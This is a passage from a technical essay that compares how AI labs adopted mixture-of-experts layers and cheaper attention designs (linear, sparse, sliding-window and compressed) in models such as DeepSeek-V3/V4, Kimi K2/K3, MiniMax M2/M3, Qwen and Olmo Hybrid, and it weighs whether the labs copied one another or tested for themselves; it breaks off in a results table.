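But the cutoff refers to active parameters, and even Kimi K3 has only 104 billion of them. Clark and colleagues still recommended experts for any model of up to 1.3 billion parameters and hoped their results would speed up adoption. They also warned that the cutoffs applied only to models trained on 130 billion tokens, as all of theirs were, and would probably rise with more training. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 100 times as many.

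Krajewski and colleagues said the advantage faded because Clark and colleagues had held the length of training and the size of each expert fixed. If a model grows but isn't trained for longer, it ends up undertrained, and this may affect an MoE model more because each expert processes only some of the tokens. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), which compares formulas, confirms that the 2022 formula includes neither the amount of data nor the size of the experts.

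To fill this gap, Krajewski and colleagues ran more than 100 experiments and defined granularity, G, as the width of an ordinary feed-forward block divided by the width of one expert. Their formula is

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β,

where N is now the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A larger G lowers the error, with diminishing returns. They concluded that an MoE model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs matches an ordinary (dense) model trained with 20 times as much computing, and that the factor passes 40 at 10²⁵ FLOPs.

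The figure of 40 is a long extrapolation. The largest MoE models in the experiments had 3.7 billion total parameters and fewer than 100 million active ones, and 10²⁵ FLOPs is roughly 100,000 times the compute used in any of the runs. The paper's explanation of the earlier result is also less secure than it looks. If short training makes MoE models fall behind at large sizes, the fitted curves for the two designs should cross when training is fixed at 130 billion tokens. With the published coefficients, they never cross, and the MoE model is ahead at every size. Fixed training length may still be the right explanation, but these experiments didn't reproduce the reversal.

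Newer studies agree that experts help, but not on whether the advantage grows with the computing budget. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that using a smaller share of the parameters for each token lowered the achievable error at all five budgets tested. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions in which extra experts mainly change a scaling law's constants rather than its exponents. In those conditions, the saving would stay at about the same factor as budgets grow.

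### Meta's two decisions

Meta gave a different reason for holding back. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says the company chose a dense transformer over a mixture of experts "to maximize training stability". The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train, so a failed run would have been very expensive. Meta also had some evidence that the benefit might be small, because Mikel Artetxe and colleagues at the company had found in 2021 that the advantage of a mixture of experts narrowed as models grew.

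DeepSeek-V3 addressed both worries five months later. DeepSeek reported that training had no irrecoverable jumps in the error and never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. At six operations per active parameter per token, training took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, less than a tenth of what Llama 3 needed. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model scored 61.6 on the MATH benchmark, against 49.0 for Llama 3, and 64.4 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, against 52.8.

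The comparison between DeepSeek's model and Llama 3 wasn't matched, because DeepSeek had increased the share of math and programming in its training data. Llama 3 was also very slightly better at plain text prediction. But labs could see without a careful ablation that a very large MoE model could train smoothly at a low cost.

Meta switched to mixture of experts with Llama 4 in April 2025, explaining that it gives higher quality than a dense model for a fixed training budget. The timing is consistent with Meta following DeepSeek, but the design doesn't match DeepSeek's very well. Llama 4 Maverick sends each token to one large routed expert and one shared expert, and half of its layers have no routed experts. According to Raschka, its experts are each four times as wide as DeepSeek-V3's. If Meta was copying DeepSeek, it left out the small experts, which were DeepSeek's main contribution.

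Llama 3 was not a case of herding either, since Mixtral was already public and Meta decided against the design for a stated technical reason. The delay in adopting mixture of experts is easier to explain by risk. Although a small lab can test the design cheaply, it is expensive to find out whether a training run costing tens of millions of dollars will stay stable, so most labs had to wait for someone else to try it.

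### How small the experts should be

MiniMax ran a controlled test of DeepSeek's idea. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares two models, each with 17.8 billion total and 2 billion active parameters and each trained on 500 billion tokens. One had 32 experts per layer and used two for each token, while the other had 128 experts per layer, each a quarter of the size, and used eight.

| Benchmark | 32 large experts | 128 small experts |
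|---|---|---|
| MATH | 19.6 | 24.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.7 | 32.5 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 27.4 | 27.8 |
| KorBench (reasoning) | 14.1 | 14.8 |

MiniMax attributes the gain to the greater variety of combinations. There are 496 ways to choose two experts out of 32, and about 1.4 trillion ways to choose eight out of 128.

Small experts did better on all five benchmarks, but only the MATH result is really persuasive. The difference on HumanEval is about five of its 164 problems. On ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options, both models did little better than guessing. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, also interprets the results as showing that the benefit depends on the task.

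The comparison was probably fair to both designs. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) found that the best learning rate and batch size depend on the share of experts in use. The best settings hardly changed when the total number of experts and the number in use both doubled and each expert's width was halved. MiniMax kept the share at one in 16 in both models, so shared training settings shouldn't have favored either one. Comparing MoE models that use different shares of their experts, or an MoE model with a dense one, requires tuning each model separately.

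Experts can also be too small. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) varied their size while keeping total and active parameters fixed. In an 18-layer model, 128 experts with eight in use had the lowest error. The error was 1.04% higher with 64 experts and four in use, 0.29% higher with 256 and 16, and 0.58% higher with 512 and 32. In a smaller model, 256 experts with 16 in use did best. Krajewski and colleagues found that one of their smaller models trained fastest at granularity 8, because at 16 the extra routing work outweighed the gain from smaller experts.

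On the curves fitted by Krajewski and colleagues, a 1% difference is equivalent to using about a fifth more compute at budgets between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOPs, which is enough to matter. A difference of 0.3% matters much less. So there is good evidence for moving from a few large experts to many small ones, but little evidence for any exact number of experts.

The popularity of the number eight hints at copying. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and MiniMax M2 all use eight experts per token. So does *Motif 3* (2026), a South Korean model that also has the same total number of experts as Kimi K2, 384. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses ten, and *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested it with fewer, without retraining. It answered 89.60% of 2,000 questions correctly with eight experts and 89.45% with ten. Simply cutting the number to five lowered the score by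 2.1 points, but a modified version of the cut lowered it by only 0.55, too little to distinguish from chance.

Researchers copy these numbers too. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) fixed its models at eight of 288 experts, based on earlier studies and the published settings of leading models. The paper acknowledges that it didn't optimize either number at the scale of its own experiments. That is a sensible way to save computing, but it means the paper's results can't count as independent support for choosing eight.

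Developers do adjust the share of parameters in use to suit their needs. *MobileMoE* (2026) looked for the best design for phones, where memory is scarce. It tested designs with up to 32 times as many expert parameters as a dense model would have, and settled on eight times. The corresponding ratio in DeepSeek-V3's MoE layers is nearly 29.

### What Kimi K2 kept

Moonshot wasn't merely copying DeepSeek-V3's design if its tests could have led it to a different one. It ran two kinds of experiment, and only one kind could have done that.

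The better-known kind is what Moonshot calls its sparsity scaling law. *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025) reports that, with computing held fixed, increasing the total number of experts consistently lowered the error. The team kept eight active experts and one shared expert throughout, according to the figure caption from Moonshot's report that Guo (2025) reproduces. These experiments adjusted a design the team had already chosen. They could justify going from 256 experts to 384, but they couldn't show whether a different number of active experts, or no shared expert, would have worked better.

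Liu describes several architecture variants that Moonshot tested, none of which beat DeepSeek-V3's structure. The tests could have led Moonshot to a different design. How strongly they support DeepSeek's design depends on how different the variants were, and Moonshot hasn't published them. If most were similar to DeepSeek-V3, the tests show that the design was well tuned, but not that a very different one would have failed.

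Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, is further evidence against herding. It has 896 experts per layer and uses 16 of them for each token. It also uses LatentMoE, which shortens each token's vector before sending it to the experts. This reduces the data that chips exchange and lets designers add experts without making each one narrower. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 also uses LatentMoE. Moonshot puts K3's overall gain in scaling efficiency over K2 at about 2.5 times. That figure covers all the changes, including those to attention and training data, so the experts' contribution is unknown.

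Leaving the standard design meant extra work. LMSYS (2026), whose SGLang software runs open models, reported that K3 broke most of the assumptions built into such programs. Engineers from LMSYS, Moonshot and Nvidia rebuilt parts of the software and had it ready on launch day. A less prominent lab might not get this help.

Moonshot still borrows when it suits the company. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* points out that K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, replaced some of K3's attention layers with a DeepSeek design.

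### Did export controls push Chinese labs toward experts?

In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. A popular explanation for the efficiency of Chinese models is that their developers had to work with fewer and weaker chips. Mixture of experts looks like a natural response, since it gets better performance from the same amount of computation.

Hardware did influence DeepSeek-V3's design. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. Data moved at 160 gigabytes per second between the eight GPUs in each machine, but at only 50 between machines. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four machines. It also wrote its own communication software and a training schedule that transfers data while the GPUs calculate.

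But the slower connections were a reason to avoid MoE. An MoE model does less arithmetic than a dense model, but it has to send each token's vector to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results. Before DeepSeek's improvements, this communication took about as long as the calculation. If the controls had limited only the connections, a dense model would have been the easier choice. A general shortage of chips favors MoE, because MoE needs less arithmetic.

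The timing also suggests that export controls alone don't explain the adoption of mixture of experts. Google had developed the method years before the controls, and several Chinese labs kept building dense models after the controls began, including DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model of January 2024 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Meta, which could buy any chip Nvidia sold, later adopted mixture of experts and gave efficiency as its reason. Every lab has a limited training budget, so a method that saves computing appeals to any of them.

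There is some evidence that Chinese labs are short of chips. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, reported that Kimi had to pause new subscriptions in July 2026 because it lacked computing power. But that was a shortage in serving customers just after a very successful launch, so it is little evidence of why Moonshot chose a mixture of experts a year or more earlier.

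The controls probably influenced how DeepSeek arranged its experts and may have made the company keener to save computing power. They don't explain why it used experts at all, since labs that could buy any chip they wanted also used them.

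## Cheaper attention at MiniMax, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Qwen

MiniMax, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team agree on mixture of experts, but between the summer of 2025 and the fall of 2026 they built quite different attention layers, and MiniMax changed its approach twice. All four want models that can work with very long texts, such as a whole code repository or the record of an agent's last few hundred steps, and they publish detailed reports and read each other's.

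### What full attention costs

In full attention, the model compares each token with the ones before it, so a text of N tokens takes about N²/2 comparisons in every attention head of every layer. That is about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million tokens, so a text a thousand times as long takes a million times as many.

Stored memory grows only in proportion to the text, but it is still a serious problem. The baseline in *DeepSeek-V4* is a common layout with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each, at two bytes per number. Each layer then stores

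2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes

per token, where the first 2 stands for one key and one value. A model with 60 such layers needs about 246 kilobytes per token, or 246 gigabytes for a million tokens. That is about three times the memory of an Nvidia H100, for a single conversation, and the model has to read all of it again for every new token it writes.

### Four remedies

A sliding-window layer attends only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. Older information can still arrive indirectly, because each layer passes some of it forward, but the distance is limited. If every layer of a 28-layer model had a 128-token window, information could travel at most about 3,600 tokens. Developers therefore keep some full-attention layers.

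Linear attention replaces the growing list of keys and values with a fixed-size matrix S. The simplest version adds every new key-value pair to S, so old and new entries blur together. The delta rule corrects the memory instead of just adding to it. In Gated DeltaNet, the version that Qwen uses, each new token with key k, value v and query q triggers four steps, which *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) sets out:

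1. Fade the whole memory: S ← αS.
2. Look up what S already holds for this key, and compute the error: e = v − Sᵀk.
3. Write the correction: S ← S + β·k·eᵀ.
4. Read the output: y = Sᵀq.

The model computes α and β, both between 0 and 1, from the token. Suppose the memory holds the value 5 for some key and the same key arrives with the value 8. Adding the new value to the old one would give 13. With α = 1, the delta rule gives 8 if β is 1 and 6.5 if β is 0.5.

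Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, gives each row of S its own α, so a layer can keep some kinds of information for a long time and drop others quickly. If all the α values are equal, it reduces to Gated DeltaNet, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out.

In Moonshot's models, S has 128 × 128 entries per head. A full-attention head stores 256 numbers per token, so S takes up as much room as the keys and values of 64 tokens. A layer that fits a million tokens into that space will lose a lot of detail.

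Compression merges the keys and values of neighboring tokens into one entry. Selection, usually called sparse attention, keeps every token but uses only a few. For each query, a small network called the indexer, which takes little compute, scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention then uses only the highest-scoring ones.

| Remedy | Main work per new token, N tokens in | Stored memory | What the layer can lose |
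|---|---|---|---|
| None (full attention) | N comparisons | Grows with N | Nothing |
| Sliding window | w comparisons | Fixed | Everything before the window |
| Linear attention | One fixed-size update | Fixed | Exact details |
| Compression, m tokens to one | N/m comparisons | Grows with N/m | Differences within a group |
| Selection of K tokens | K comparisons, plus a cheap scan of all N | Grows with N | Tokens the indexer misses |

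Selection alone reduces the arithmetic but still stores everything. A hybrid model with three linear layers for every full layer stores only a quarter as much, but each full layer still makes as many comparisons as before, so the model can cut comparisons by at most a factor of four. These limits give developers a reason to combine the methods.

### MiniMax turns back to full attention

MiniMax was an early adopter of linear attention. Its M1 model of June 2025 had 456 billion parameters and could process texts of a million tokens. It had seven layers of Lightning attention, a linear method, for each full-attention layer. This also reduced the compute needed for reinforcement learning, because the model writes a great deal of text during that stage. MiniMax put the hardware rental cost of M1's reinforcement learning at about $535,000.

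M2, released in October 2025, had full attention in all 62 layers. So many people asked why that Haohai Sun, the head of its pretraining, wrote a public explanation titled *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

The main problem was measurement. While MiniMax was developing Text-01, the model M1 was based on, its small hybrids did as well as full attention on the usual benchmarks of knowledge, math and long texts. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several facts to reach an answer. The team devised new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. But nobody knew whether those tests would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses they didn't cover. On harder tasks, it also takes far more computing to tell a real difference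 from chance.

The software was a further obstacle, and Sun named three problems with linear attention:

- **Low precision.** Servers save memory by storing numbers with fewer digits. A linear layer updates the same memory at every token, so rounding errors can build up. M1 had already run into serious precision problems in reinforcement learning.
- **Prefix caching.** An agent sends nearly the same conversation again after each step, and a server can reuse the stored keys and values for the part that hasn't changed. A linear layer has only a running summary, so the server needs to have saved a copy of it at the right point.
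- **Speculative decoding.** A small module guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. If the main model rejects a guess, a linear layer has to restore an earlier state of its memory.

Sun wrote that, in theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention once the input reaches a few thousand tokens, but that these problems kept real systems from getting the benefit. He thought all three were solvable and said MiniMax was still working on more efficient attention.

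Moonshot's prices suggest how much prefix caching is worth. Moonshot charges $3.00 per million input tokens for Kimi K3, but $0.30 if they are already in the cache, and it reports that over 90% of input tokens in coding work are cached. At 90%, the average price is $0.57 per million input tokens. A lab that couldn't cache would struggle to compete on price for coding agents, even with a cheaper attention layer.

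### The sliding-window test

MiniMax published no figures for the multi-hop deficits. The numbers in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* come from a different experiment, in which the company replaced some of the full attention with sliding windows.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Extracting common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
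| Answering several lookups, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translating a rare language from a supplied grammar book | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 23.1 | 27.2 |
| τ²-bench, retail customer service | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| τ²-bench, telecom customer service | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The last four rows are for models that had also gone through a first round of post-training. Raschka called the result more nuanced than a simple win for full attention. The two designs perform about equally well on short texts, but sliding windows clearly hurt performance on very long ones, and MiniMax was building a model for agents, which produce very long texts.

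An important limitation of the test is that MiniMax converted a model that had learned with full attention instead of training the sliding-window models from scratch. It added the windows and continued training for hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Sun attributes the failure to attention heads learning to search the whole text early in pretraining and hardly being able to change afterwards. If so, the experiment mostly measures how hard it is to convert a model, and a model that had sliding windows from the start might have learned to manage with its few full-attention layers.

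Other labs have had better results with sliding windows. Xiaomi reports in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) that its sliding-window hybrids matched or beat full attention. It attributes much of this to learned attention sinks, the extra softmax term that DeepSeek-V4 also uses. Sun insisted that sinks had nothing to do with MiniMax's failure, and MiniMax had tried adding sink tokens. Bertsch and colleagues, who trained their models from scratch instead of converting them, also found that sliding windows badly hurt long-text performance in models with grouped-query attention, which M2 has. So MiniMax had a good reason not to convert M2, but its experiment doesn't show that sliding windows are a bad choice in general.

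M2 is also a fairly clear case of a lab trusting its own results instead of copying its competitors. Two months earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-OSS, which uses sliding-window attention in half its layers, and Google's Gemma 3 also used it. Sun wrote that the structure of GPT-OSS surprised his team, and he recommended both models to anyone interested in the method.

### MiniMax turns again

M3, released in June 2026, has full attention in its first three layers and sparse attention in the other 57. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which Sun co-wrote, describes the method.

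The indexer scores every earlier token, divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens, and gives each block the score of its highest-scoring token. The main attention then reads 16 blocks, always including the current one, so each query uses at most 2,048 tokens. The indexer selects blocks separately for each group of query heads. The ordinary training error provides no signal for choosing blocks, so the indexer is trained to match the main layer's attention weights.

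The savings follow from a simple formula. Averaged over a text of N tokens, the work per token in the test model, which had 64 query heads and 4 key-value heads, is

full attention: 2 × 64 × 128 × N

sparse attention: 4 × 128 × N + 4 × 64 × 128 × 2,048.

The paper doesn't give the size of the index vectors alongside the formula, but 128 reproduces its result. At about a million tokens, the formula gives 604 million operations instead of 17.2 billion, a 28.4-fold reduction. The measured speedups were smaller, 14.2 times for reading a prompt and 7.6 times for writing, because finding and collecting the selected blocks takes time. The indexer accounts for almost 90% of the remaining operations because it still scans the whole text.

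This time MiniMax compared three models, each with 109 billion parameters and trained on 3 trillion tokens. One used full attention, one used sparse attention almost from the start, and one switched from full to sparse after 2.6 trillion tokens. The model trained with sparse attention beat the full-attention model on 24 of 30 benchmarks, mostly by small margins. The converted model was slightly worse on many of them. After extra training on long texts, it scored 45.9 on HELMET at 128,000 tokens, against 46.5 for full attention, and 72.1 on RULER, the benchmark that includes the word-extraction test, against 72.0.

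Conversion therefore worked much better with selection than it had with sliding windows. That fits Sun's explanation, because a head that has learned to search the whole text can keep doing so if the indexer finds the right blocks, but not if the layer has access to only the most recent tokens. Lai and colleagues do mention a remaining gap in long-text retrieval.

Selection also avoids most of the software problems that had put MiniMax off linear attention. It has no running memory to round or restore, and a server can cache the ordinary keys and values as before. Lai and colleagues say they chose this kind of attention to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible. This is a mild form of lock-in, in which the tools built for standard attention still allowed a change but made selection much easier to adopt than linear attention.

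The basic idea was not new. Lai and colleagues list several earlier methods, including DeepSeek's. Before the release, VentureBeat quoted Elie Bakouch of the AI infrastructure company Prime Intellect, who likened M3's selection of blocks to DeepSeek-V4's, except that M3 reads the real keys and values rather than a compressed version. MiniMax took the general approach from existing work, made its own version, and tested it against full attention at large scale.

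### Moonshot bets on linear layers

In the same month that MiniMax gave up linear attention, Moonshot published results in its favor. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 48-billion-parameter hybrid that uses Kimi Delta Attention in three layers out of four. Trained with the same recipe, it beat a full-attention model across the tasks evaluated, stored up to 75% less and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. One would expect a 75% reduction in storage if three layers in four store almost nothing.

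Moonshot also compared layer ratios in small 16-layer models, using the same amount of computing for each. *Kimi Linear* gives the results as perplexities, so lower is better. The validation texts differ a good deal from the training texts.

| Linear layers per full layer | Perplexity in training | Perplexity on validation texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full attention only) | 9.45 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
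| 3 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

Three to one is the best ratio here by a small margin. One to one is worse by 0.01 on the validation texts, and seven to one is worse by 0.05. Quality hardly changes over this range, so Moonshot could choose a ratio largely for its efficiency.

These results and MiniMax's can both be right. M1 lacked the delta rule, because lightning attention adds new values to a fading memory without first checking what is already there. Moonshot tested several linear methods on small artificial tasks, such as repeating a long sequence backwards or recalling which number went with which letter. Mamba-2, which also has a fading memory but no delta rule, failed all of them in that setup, while Kimi Delta Attention did best. M1 also had a smaller share of full-attention layers than Moonshot's model. MiniMax may therefore have run into the limits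 of an older kind of linear layer rather than of linear attention in general. But Moonshot's test model was about a tenth the size of M1, and MiniMax had reported that the problems appeared only at scale.

Moonshot then kept the same three-to-one ratio of linear to full-attention layers in Kimi K3, a July 2026 model that is almost 60 times as large as the test model and has a context of a million tokens. K3's strong results show that a model with mostly linear layers can reach the top group of open models. But there is no full-attention K3 to compare it with, so the results don't show whether linear attention made the model worse.

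The company also dealt with one of Sun's three software problems itself. Kimi Delta Attention doesn't fit the usual kind of prefix caching, so Moonshot wrote a kind that works with it and contributed the code to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models. That will make these layers easier for the next lab to use. Arthur described this sort of increasing return, but here it helps the challenger.

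### Qwen tests one hybrid and builds another

Qwen had moved to linear layers slightly earlier, with Qwen3-Next in September 2025. That model and Qwen3.5, from February 2026, have three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full-attention layer. The August 2026 report on Qwen3.8-Next's design includes the most useful comparison, because it covers three designs. The team trained 25-billion-parameter models on 400 billion tokens of short texts and 80 billion of longer ones. The average score on nine benchmarks was 49.9 for full attention, 51.2 for a hybrid with sliding windows and 53.8 for a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat full attention on eight of the nine.

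This gain is surprisingly large for a change meant mainly to save money. But none of the nine benchmarks tests very long texts, where MiniMax saw its problems. The Qwen team also warns that the comparison doesn't show which component caused each improvement. The team published the comparison six months after Qwen3.5, so it can't by itself show what evidence Qwen had when it first chose the design.

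The remaining full-attention layers still needed a lot of compute on long texts. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the team replaced them with sparse attention. They followed DeepSeek's approach but used an indexer that rates groups of four tokens, which cuts the compute for the scan to about a quarter. The switch to sparse attention barely changed the training error. On a test of finding eight similar items in a text, the sparse version scored 40.5 at 512,000 tokens, against 30.7 for full attention, but was about one point worse at 128,000 and 256,000.

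Z.ai had found another way to reduce the indexer's computation, which was to have several layers share one selection. Qwen tried this too, but it worked worse than Qwen's own method. The team attributes this to the three linear layers between full-attention layers in a hybrid, which make the same tokens less likely to be relevant to each full-attention layer. Qwen also borrowed a related technique from Z.ai for speculative decoding, where it caused no significant loss.

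A good design for one model can be a poor choice for another because their existing architectures differ. Qwen's earlier decision to use linear layers, for example, changed which kind of sparse attention suited it best.

### DeepSeek combines compression and selection

DeepSeek's main models have no linear attention layers. Its 2025 model, V3.2, added token selection to latent attention. According to *MISA* (2026), an indexer rates every earlier token, and all the heads in a layer read the same selected set.

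V4, from April 2026, adds heavy compression by merging groups of tokens. One kind of layer merges small groups and then selects among the merged entries, while the other merges much larger groups and reads all the merged entries. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that in the smaller V4-Flash, 21 layers select 512 entries each and 20 layers read a memory compressed 128 to 1. At a million tokens, each of those 20 layers has about 7,800 entries to read. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

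DeepSeek estimates that, at a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro does 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and needs 10% as much stored memory. V4-Flash does 10% as much arithmetic and needs 7% as much memory. Compared with the common layout described earlier, V4 needs about 2% of the memory, so 246 gigabytes would become about 5. The new attention accounts for part of this saving. DeepSeek also stores most of the numbers in one byte instead of two, which by itself saves nearly half.

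These figures measure efficiency. The evidence on quality is weaker, because DeepSeek changed the optimizer, the connections between layers and the training data along with the attention. V4-Flash beats V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's own tests of the pretrained models despite being much smaller, so the new attention can't have done great harm. But the comparison can't show whether full attention would have done better.

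### Releases since August 2026

Labs still differ in how they design attention. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 58 releases from 14 model families. None of the six releases from 2022 and 2023 mixed kinds of attention. Nine of 25 did in 2024 and 2025, and 17 of 27 in the first nine months of 2026. Tan and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, conclude that attention designs are diversifying, not converging. They chose the models by hand, so the exact shares don't mean much, but the trend is strong.

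They also list eleven of the highest-scoring open models on September 22, 2026, including Kimi K3, MiniMax M3 and three Qwen3.8 models. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro has six sliding-window layers for each full-attention layer. K2-Horizon, released in September, still has full attention in every layer, so a developer can reach the top group without any of the four remedies. All eleven models have at least some layers that can look up individual tokens or small groups of them, so none relies on a running memory alone.

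Like Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, some of the newest models combine methods from different labs. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August, has 34 layers of Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention and 11 layers of DeepSeek's sparse attention. The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (October 2026) describes an adaptation of DeepSeek's indexer that rates blocks of text using special summary tokens.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model whose developers adopted Kimi Delta Attention in November after comparing it with Gated DeltaNet. In models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, Kimi Delta Attention lowered the error by about 0.02 and raised math scores by 2 to 6 points. These results are useful support for Moonshot's claim because they come from a different lab with different data.

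### What the labs borrowed and what they tested

| Model | Borrowed | Compared in the developer's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | The delta rule with fading; DeepSeek's latent attention | In Kimi Linear: the hybrid against full attention, and five layer ratios |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Gated DeltaNet; DeepSeek's approach to selection | The hybrid against full attention and sliding windows; its indexer against Z.ai's shared selections |
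| MiniMax M3 | Selection with a trained indexer | Sparse against full attention, both from the start and by conversion |
| AliceAI-Foundation | Kimi Delta Attention | Kimi Delta Attention against Gated DeltaNet |

Every lab in the table borrowed its starting point and ran a test that could have gone against the borrowed idea. This is closer to the critical social learning of Enquist and colleagues, in which individuals copy and then check, and it is not herding as the cascade model describes it.

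The labs' agreement on linear attention is only partly independent, though. Songlin Yang, who led the 2024 work on Gated DeltaNet, also co-wrote *Kimi Linear*. Qwen's and Moonshot's layers both derive from Gated DeltaNet, so their success counts as two tests of the same idea.

A few settings look more like conventions. The 3:1 ratio appears in Qwen3-Next, Kimi K3 and AliceAI-Foundation, and GLM-5.3-Flash comes very close to it. Meta's Muse Spark Open uses the same ratio with sliding-window layers, which are quite different. Judging by Moonshot's own figures, any ratio from 1:1 to 7:1 would give about the same quality. MiniMax and Qwen also both let each query select 2,048 tokens, as DeepSeek had in V3.2. Qwen tested different token group sizes and numbers of indexer heads, but its report doesn't describe testing any other number of selected tokens.

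### Why capable labs chose differently

Different needs explain only part of the disagreement. All four labs want to serve coding agents cheaply and have aimed to handle texts of a million tokens, but their starting points differed more. DeepSeek already had a compressed cache and engineers who were used to writing their own GPU code. MiniMax had M2, which used plain grouped-query attention, along with software to match and a bad experience with linear layers. Moonshot and Qwen had linear layers that worked. Each lab's next step was sensible given what it already had, so the outcome depended on each lab's history even though all four were testing.

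These starting points had more influence because the options were nearly equal in quality. MiniMax's sparse and full-attention models had almost identical training errors, and so did Qwen's. When several options predict text about equally well, a lab can choose the one that suits its software. The choice still matters to users because the options differ a lot in price and speed.

But designs that tie on today's benchmarks may still differ in ways the benchmarks miss. MiniMax's first hybrid also seemed to match full attention. Moonshot and Qwen made different choices about using rotary position encoding in the full-attention layers of a hybrid. Moonshot left it out and got better results on long texts. Qwen saw little difference until after post-training, when the version without it was much more likely to write endlessly, so Qwen kept it.

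The labs are changing their attention designs quickly, which is the strongest sign that they are still searching for what works. MiniMax used three kinds of attention in about a year. Qwen replaced full attention in one model in August 2026 and kept it in another released the same month. The combinations of linear and sparse layers are only a few months old, so nobody has had long to find their weaknesses.

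The labs do all keep some way to look up particular parts of the earlier text, and this agreement looks like discovery rather than copying. Moonshot names long-text retrieval as the main weakness of purely linear models, and Qwen kept full attention for the same reason. Mishra and colleagues and Lahoti and colleagues separately measured the weakness in other recurrent designs.

The rest is harder to judge, because each lab mostly compared its own design with full attention. Such tests can show that several designs needing less compute are good enough to replace full attention in most layers, but not whether Moonshot's linear layers are better or worse than DeepSeek's compression. Comparing those two would require models of both kinds with the same data, training compute and tuning effort.

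## Olmo Hybrid, a matched test against the transformer

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has run one of the closest comparisons of a hybrid with a transformer. It released the transformer, Olmo 3, in November 2025 and Olmo Hybrid in March 2026. Both have about 7 billion parameters, and Ai2 reused most of Olmo 3's training recipe for the hybrid. The hybrid learned faster in pretraining but was harder to turn into a good assistant.

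### How the two models differ

Three of every four layers in Olmo 3 use a sliding window, and the fourth uses full attention. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet, the linear layer that Qwen also uses, and kept the full-attention layers. The experiment therefore compares linear layers with sliding windows, not with full attention throughout. The new layers need a few extra parameters, so the team used slightly fewer and narrower heads. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and Olmo 3 has 6.8 billion, and the two models trained at about the same speed.

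Ai2 also changed the layer's update rule. When a token with key k arrives, Qwen's version multiplies the memory by I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, and Ai2's multiplies it by I − 2βkkᵀ. Suppose a row of the memory holds the numbers 5 and 8, k is (1, −1)/√2 and β is 1. Ignoring fading and the new value, Qwen's rule replaces both numbers with their average, 6.5, while Ai2's rule swaps them. A layer that can swap stored items can track a program's variables as their values are exchanged.

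The match is close but not exact. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid*, the hybrid used an improved data mix that Ai2 had prepared for a larger model, Olmo 3 32B. Ai2 also doubled the batch size for mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data. Some of the hybrid's gain could come from these changes. Ai2 also did only one full run of each design.

### What the hybrid gained in pretraining

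The hybrid matched Olmo 3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens, a nearly twofold gain in efficiency. It reached the same prediction error on text from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, with 35% fewer tokens, a gain of about 1.5 times. The Common Crawl result is probably the better guide to general learning, because MMLU covers only one kind of task.

| Group of tests | Olmo 3, after pretraining | Hybrid, after pretraining | Olmo 3, after mid-training | Hybrid, after mid-training |
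|---|---|---|---|---|
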